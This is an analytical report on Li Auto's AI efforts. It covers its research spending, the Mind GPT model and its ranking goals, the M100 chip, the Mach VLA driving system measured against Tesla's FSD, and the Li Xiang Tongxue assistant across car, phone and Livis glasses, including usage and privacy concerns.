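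An interviewer told Zhan that the leading Chinese companies had spent heavily on data and computing, expecting to pull away from the rest, but the gaps had narrowed and the scaling law did not seem to have taken effect. Zhan offered no scaling curve in reply. He said that many weaker competitors had disappeared, and that lasting advantages came from controlling the whole system and from tedious work such as cleaning data. His logarithmic relationship would explain the narrowing, because when returns diminish, a follower gains more from each new clip than the leader does.

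Li Auto had also begun to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and learns from the results. For Mach VLA it increased reinforcement learning fifteenfold and imitation learning by 50 percent. This is a sensible response to Li's worry about compressed memories, but outsiders can now infer much less about how good the system will be from the number of clips, the basis of the 2024 forecast.

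### Half of the research budget

Li Auto's annual report confirms Li's figure for total research and development spending. The company spent 11.07 billion yuan in 2024, or 7.7 percent of revenue, compared with 10.59 billion yuan in 2023. The income statement reports this spending as a single line, so the claim that nearly half went to AI depends on Li's word. If he was right, the company spent a little over 5 billion yuan on AI.

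Four teams shared that money, so Mind GPT had only part of it. When asked whether he would give up the assistant or driving if he had to choose, Li said he would cut something else.

Li Auto's research costs rose 4.6 percent in 2024, much less than revenue, even as Li Xiang's language about AI became more ambitious. In the fourth quarter they were 31 percent lower than a year earlier, which the company attributed to lower spending on products and technologies and lower pay for staff. AI could still have taken a larger share of the smaller total, but the accounts do not show this.

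On the results call, a company representative said that AI spending would grow substantially over the next few years and that cash from operations would pay for most of it. This made the AI plan dependent on car sales just before they fell. 天天值得买 reported that Li Auto's revenue fell 36.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and that it made a net loss of 624 million yuan, after a profit of 2.8 billion in the same quarter of 2024. Li Auto could draw on its reserves, which stood at 112.8 billion yuan at the end of 2024, but it would then have to decide how long to keep funding the research, a decision it could put off while profits covered the spending.

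### A place in China's top three

Li told his team that Mind GPT had to be among the top three language models in China, and that he would pay for whatever computing power this required. He did not want to compare it only with other carmakers' models. He allowed "the next few years" for this at one point in the interview, but elsewhere gave 2025 as the target for reaching the top three in language and first place in China in spatial intelligence, his term for driving.

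He never said which ranking would count. Language models can be ranked by test scores, user preference or number of users, and these rankings differ. Li Auto came closest to reporting a result in June 2026, when it said Mind-Pro was in the industry's "first tier" at following instructions, understanding long texts, mathematical reasoning and using tools. It also said Mind-Pro outperformed most mainstream models overall as an agent.

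Li Auto probably missed its top-three target, at least for 2025. A model can be in the first tier and beat most others without ranking in the top three. If the company had reached the top three, it would have had good reason to say so, particularly at an event meant to prove its skill in AI.

The press comparisons of early 2025 gave Li some support for claiming first place in China in driving. 三言科技's *理想高管称除特斯拉FSD外国内暂无智驾第一梯队* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Zhan, Li's own head of foundation models, believed no Chinese system belonged in the global first tier alongside Tesla's.

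### Three companies and one chip

Li redefined the contest in January 2026, when he forecast that at most three companies would combine models, chips, operating systems and embodied intelligence, according to Internet Info Agency. A company can belong to this group without being among the best at any of the four. The forecast is hard to test because Li did not say how good each part had to be. Tesla is an obvious member. XPeng has its own chip, driving model and humanoid robot, so it needs only an operating system that Li would accept.

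Xie gave 光子星球 a more careful version. While a technology is changing quickly, he said, companies that want to lead have to design everything together. Once it settles, specialists take over the parts, as they had in personal computers by about 2010. If he is right, Li Auto's advantage from doing everything itself could be temporary even if the strategy works.

He also said that a carmaker needs annual revenue of at least 100 billion yuan, with at least 10 percent going to research, before it can sensibly spend several hundred million a year on a chip. Li Auto met the revenue threshold in 2024 but spent less than 10 percent on research. Its revenue of 23 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 would fall short at 92 billion over a full year, although the first quarter is usually weak.

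The M100 chip is the best-documented part of the plan. Li Auto promised on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025 to deliver the chip in 2026, and it did so in the L9 Livis. Xie, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *M100*, a paper accepted for the industry track of the computer-architecture conference ISCA. They found Nvidia's general-purpose chips expensive and full of features a car does not use. Chips like Tesla's, which build particular operations into the hardware, are efficient but can become outdated when the models change. The M100 is meant to fall between these two designs.

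An ordinary processor works through a list of instructions and fetches data as it needs them, keeping copies in caches, which are small, fast memories. The M100 uses a "dataflow" design, in which an operation starts when its data arrive. One unit writes its results into a buffer and raises a counter. The next unit starts when that counter shows the data are ready, and raises another counter when the buffer is free again. Because a neural network performs much the same sequence of calculations each time, software can plan most of this traffic in advance, and the chip can do without most of its caches. The chip has 56 processing blocks that work this way.

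Xie and colleagues report that the M100 outperforms general-purpose chips on driving models and makes fuller use of its hardware. For language models, they claim only that the chip can run them. Limited memory bandwidth is a likely reason for the difference. The M100 can read at most 273 gigabytes a second from memory, and a language model normally has to read all its active weights for each token it produces. A model with 7 billion active weights of one byte each could therefore produce at most 39 tokens a second on one chip, or about 11 in the 0.28 seconds Mach VLA takes to respond.

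财闻's *理想汽车:马赫VLA2026年Q4对标特斯拉FSD V14* (2026) gives a headline figure of 1,280 trillion operations a second for each M100 chip, and the Livis has two. Xie said that one was enough for current driving and the other was for the next stage. He claimed three times the performance of Nvidia's Thor-U and called the M100 the best in the world among chips available to buy for comparison. He also offered to let outsiders test it, but until they do, its ranking is less well established than its design.

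### Catching up with Tesla

Li Auto's most specific promise at the June launch was that Mach VLA would match version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the fourth quarter of 2026. Zhan had spent two weeks in Silicon Valley trying out FSD. FSD still requires a driver to supervise it, so matching it would not make a Li Auto car L4.

He was very confident about matching Tesla on the basic experience, meaning how safe, efficient and comfortable the car feels. But he said only Tesla's cars had certain other abilities, such as reversing to let others pass and reacting to potholes. Zhan wondered aloud where Tesla had found so much data on reversing, and he suspected that Li Auto would need changes to its architecture as well as more data.

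The company kept to the first part of its schedule. Sun reports that Li told shareholders in May that a model trained on data from the new cars would show very obvious improvement by about the end of September. On 10 September he announced that Mach VLA 2.0 had begun rolling out to existing AD Max cars, which have nearly a million owners, according to 第一财经's *理想汽车李想：马赫VLA 2.0开始陆续推送至已交付AD Max车型* (2026). Zhan had said these older cars would get a trimmed version because they have Nvidia chips, so owners of the Livis are the ones who can judge whether Li Auto has caught up.

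The deadline is 31 December 2026 and had not yet passed in early December. XPeng had set a similar goal for August but defined it more narrowly, as matching the overall performance of FSD V14.2 in Silicon Valley. Li Auto did not name a test, and Zhan said the company still had to work out with users and journalists how to weigh safety, comfort and efficiency. Tesla's supervised system is now available in China, so independent drivers could compare a Li Auto and a Tesla fairly by driving both on the same Chinese roads and counting the takeovers.

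## Li Xiang Tongxue, from the car to the phone

Li Xiang Tongxue, whose name means roughly "classmate Ideal", began as the voice assistant in Li Auto's cars. Li Auto presented Mind GPT, the language model behind the assistant, in June 2023 and released it that December. Since 27 December 2024, anyone with a suitable phone has been able to try the assistant without a Li Auto car.

According to Li Auto's release for its January 2025 software update, a driver could set up a one-off task by voice, and the car would carry it out at once or later. The assistant also recommended restaurants, drew pictures and turned long articles into two-speaker podcasts. An optional display on the passenger screen showed the steps the assistant took to answer a request.

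The technology site Leikeji (雷科技) reported three figures that Li gave for the assistant during the AI Talk. People had activated it 2.38 billion times since Mind GPT reached the cars, it completed 96 percent of tasks, and user satisfaction was 96.2 percent. These figures come from the company, which did not define them.

The number of activations is at least plausible. If the count began in December 2023, it works out to about 6.5 million a day, or around seven for each car on the road. It could include accidental activations and commands repeated after a misunderstanding. The completion rate depends on what counts as a task, since opening a window is much easier than planning a trip with two stops. Even at 96 percent, someone who gave seven commands a day would have about two failures a week. The satisfaction figure means little unless we know whom the company surveyed and what questions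 it asked.

ASDReports' *Mind GPT*, a page promoting a market-research report, gives a much larger figure of 120 million requests a day, with 98.7 percent accuracy, as of January 2025. At that rate, the cars would have passed 2.38 billion requests in 20 days. One activation can lead to several requests, but an average of eighteen is hard to believe.

### Why Li wanted an app

Zhang asked Li whether moving the assistant to phones was a strategic decision or an experiment. In 天天值得买's text of the interview, he says it was less complicated than that. He expected that, in the long run, a true large-model product would operate every device and have access to every service, provided its maker had mastered the foundation model. An assistant that existed only in a car could never do this.

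His other reason was that he wanted existing customers and their families to have the same assistant on phones and computers, and later on glasses. Li Auto had more than a million owners, or 3 to 5 million people with their families by Li's estimate. Li Xiang Tongxue was the first AI that many owners' children had used, and they drew pictures with it or talked to it about homework.

The second reason is modest and sensible, but it only justifies an app for Li Auto families. The first justifies opening the app to everyone but is much harder to act on. In its own cars, Li Auto controls the operating system and can let the assistant work the windows, seats and navigation. On a phone, however good Li Auto's model is, Apple or an Android manufacturer decides what an app may do, and the companies that run shops, maps and payments decide whether to let an outside assistant use their services.

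Zhang also pointed out that general assistants were already a crowded market. Li replied that Apple had been able to go further because it didn't sell only Macs. But Apple mostly expanded by making new devices it controlled, so the comparison suits Li Auto's later glasses better than its phone app. Li Auto was more cautious in its summary of the event, arguing that many teams were still at the chatbot stage, so every entrant had a chance, and that a million families would let it follow good competitors while spending its money more effectively.

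### Launch day

The app had two functions at launch. One answered questions with the help of web search, and also handled writing and translation. The other, "See the World" (看世界), used the phone's camera to identify things such as menus, paintings, plants, animals and cars. Li Auto said this function could recognise more than a thousand kinds of everyday object. Users had to log in but did not have to own a Li Auto car.

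Leikeji downloaded the app that day and compared it with ChatGPT and two popular Chinese assistants, Doubao from ByteDance and Kimi from Moonshot AI.

| Task | Li Xiang Tongxue | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why Elon Musk's xAI attracted 6 billion dollars of investment | Adequate answer in about 3 seconds | ChatGPT about as fast; Doubao 6 seconds; Kimi 7 seconds, with the fullest answer |
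| Write a short promotional text for Leikeji's trip to the CES trade fair | Suitable length | Doubao also suitable; Kimi too long, and mistook Leikeji for an exhibitor; ChatGPT bland |
| Write an article on Google's progress in generating images and video | Answered the question but wrote no article | All three wrote something; only Doubao's was a proper article |
| Identify an ornamental plant through the camera | Winter wheat | ChatGPT said chives |
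| Describe today's weather from the camera's view | Quoted weather data | ChatGPT described what it could see |

Leikeji found that Kimi and Doubao had no equivalent vision function, so it compared only ChatGPT and Li Xiang Tongxue. Both recognised common objects such as a water bottle and a computer, and both failed on new phones and obscure gadgets. When the tester asked whether a plant was really chives, ChatGPT suggested asking the staff. Leikeji was impressed that Li Xiang Tongxue could tell whether the user was talking to it or to somebody nearby.

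Leikeji concluded that Li Xiang Tongxue was close to its rivals on basic tasks, good at vision and weak at writing. A few prompts are too few to rank the apps. Suppose two apps each identify 80 percent of plants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On any single plant, there is a 32 percent chance that one will be right and the other wrong, so a result like the winter wheat one would be common even if the apps were equally good. The answer times come from one question on launch day, which Li Xiang Tongxue had suggested, and that may have helped it. Its failure to write an article on a topic it had also suggested is a little more informative, because Li Auto advertised that the app could write articles.

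### DeepSeek alongside Mind GPT

In its January release, Li Auto promised podcasts and drawings for greeting cards before the Spring Festival at the end of the month, although Leikeji had found no image generation in the app at launch. On 19 February 2025, the company added R1 and V3, two models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, to the app alongside Mind GPT.

DeepSeek had released R1 only 30 days earlier. The model was trained to reason at length before answering, and anyone could download it. Many Chinese companies, including other carmakers, added DeepSeek's models at about the same time, so Li Auto may have been responding to demand for a famous name as much as to any weakness in Mind GPT. Still, Li Auto would have had less reason to add DeepSeek's model if its own had been clearly better.

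The episode weakens Li's claim that the foundation model is a watershed, at least for a phone assistant, because a rival with no model of its own could have added DeepSeek's just as quickly. Li Auto still kept developing Mind GPT and used a later version in its next device.

### The Livis glasses

Li Auto began selling its Livis smart glasses on 3 December 2025, from 1,999 yuan. TechNode's *Li Auto launches Livis AI smart glasses with 36g lightweight design* (2025) describes a 12-megapixel camera, open-ear speakers and a battery that lasts up to 18.8 hours. The glasses use Li Auto's MindGPT-4o model. They also run an upgraded Li Xiang Tongxue on the company's own operating system (Wu, *China's Li Auto Launches First AI Smart Glasses for USD285*, 2025), which gives Li Auto the control that it lacks on a phone.

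Caixin's *Li Auto Makes Consumer Tech Leap With Smart Glasses Launch* (2025) calls the glasses the company's first consumer technology product and an attempt to diversify after its first quarterly loss in nearly three years. The loss cannot have prompted the project, because Feng Junwei, who runs Li Auto's device business, dates the idea to 2024 in 证券时报's *理想汽车冯君威：AI眼镜的终局不是替代手机 是做个人AI的全场景入口*, and Li had mentioned glasses in the AI Talk interview.

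Feng wants the glasses to give the AI a view of the user's whole day, including time outside the car. He also said many owners bought them largely to control the car without taking out a phone, for example to warm it up or turn on the seat massage. That makes them sound more like a good car accessory than a general AI device. Li called them the company's best AI "accessory" (附件), according to Huanqiu, and said a smart speaker was under consideration. But the glasses can also control Teslas, and Li Auto plans to connect more devices, so the company does not intend them only for its own drivers.

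Sina's *理想：AI眼镜Livis二代明年下半年上市！原生鸿蒙版App正在开发Livis* (2026) summarises Li Auto's answers to users' questions in August 2026. Owners of the new L9, L8 and L6 could already use the Livis glasses to tell the car to park, leave a parking space, or move forwards or backwards, and other models were to follow that month. The glasses could also connect to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. Some users had connected another agent, Hermes, themselves.

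The company expects a second generation of the glasses in the second half of 2027. It is working with the optics firm Zeiss to assess a display in the lenses, but thinks the technology still makes glasses too heavy and uncomfortable to wear for long. Gasgoo's *Li Auto's Second-Gen Livis AI Glasses, to Launch in Second Half* (2026) also reports work on an app for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. Until the app is ready, people with recent Huawei phones have to run the Android version through a compatibility tool.

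### What the assistant could do by late 2026

The app's App Store entry is undated, but its latest update adds an official link to Hermes, which Li Auto had not yet provided in August 2026. By that update, the app had gained research for longer questions, note-taking, drawing in several styles and remote control of the car. It could also read data from Garmin sports watches and send users reports on their exercise and sleep. It drew on posts from the social network Xiaohongshu to answer questions about photos taken with the glasses.

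Most of these functions belong to the first of Li's three stages, in which AI helps and a person decides. A few go further.

| Function | What the person does | What the AI does | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, translation, drawing, recognising objects | Asks, then judges the result | Produces an answer or picture | First |
| Research | Sets a question, then checks the report | Works through several steps | First, approaching the second |
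| Parking by voice | Gives one command | Drives the car into or out of a space | Second, for a narrow task |
| Work through Hermes or OpenClaw | Gives a task | Passes it to an outside agent | Second, with someone else's agent |
| Health reports and daily news | Nothing, once connected | Sends information unasked | A small part of the third |

Parking and the round trip to the charger that Li Auto demonstrated in June 2026 come closest to Li's idea of an assistant that finishes a job alone. In both cases, Li Xiang Tongxue passes on the instruction and the car's driving system does most of the work. On a computer, an outside agent does the work. This is a practical way to give users more, but it differs from the single product Li described, which would be built on its maker's own model and able to use everything.

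The health reports arrive without a request, as the third stage requires, but calendar reminders do too. Feng gave an example closer to Li's household manager, in which a user about to go out says "I'm very tired today" and the glasses have the car warm up, adjust the seat and plan a route. He described it as something for the future, and the user in his example still has to speak first.

Li Auto has been better at putting the assistant on more devices than at making it independent. A year after the interview, it was available in the car, on the phone and in glasses, much as Li had said it would be. In September 2026, *理想同学APP隐藏功能*, by the user 枫叶群舞Puzza (2026), showed that voice control from the phone also worked with older models from 2022, and called it a hidden function.

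### How many people use it

Li Auto does not appear to have published user numbers for the app, and there seems to be no independent test of the later versions as broad as Leikeji's. Feng said that daily wearing time is an important measure of the glasses' quality, but he gave no figure.

The leading assistants have far more users. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. If all 3 to 5 million people Li had in mind used his app every month, the app would have had about 1 percent of Doubao's audience. Li Auto has sold many more cars since the interview, but the same calculation would still give fewer than 10 million people. These rankings exclude assistants built into devices, so they would miss people who talk to Li Xiang Tongxue only in the car.

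The English-language App Store entry shows a score of 4.4 out of 5 from 17 ratings. Apple counts ratings separately for each country, so these probably come from outside China and are almost no guide to the app's popularity there. An app for Li Auto families could be worthwhile with a few million users, but one meant to compete as a general assistant would need far more.

### Privacy and children

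Li Auto states on the app's privacy label, which developers fill in themselves, that it may use data about how people use the app to track them across other companies' apps and websites. It says it may also collect location, diagnostics and content users provide, but that it does not link these to anyone's identity. The app can use a phone's location even when the app is closed.

The label seems inconsistent with some of the app's functions. It does not list health or fitness data, although the app reads Garmin measurements and writes personal reports from them. Remote control also requires the company to know which car belongs to which account. The label may still be accurate, because Apple does not count data as collected if it stays on the phone or if the developer keeps it only long enough to answer a request. Or it may be out of date. Either way, users cannot learn from the label what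 happens to their sleep records.

The app is rated 13+. The reasons listed include occasional medical information and references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs, as well as content from other users. Yet Li had cited children's enthusiasm for the assistant as a reason to make the app, and it includes a "little deskmate" (小同桌) that plays a snow princess or an old man from Beijing. The rating lets parents block the app on a younger child's phone, but it has no effect in the back seat of the car, where many of those children first used the assistant.
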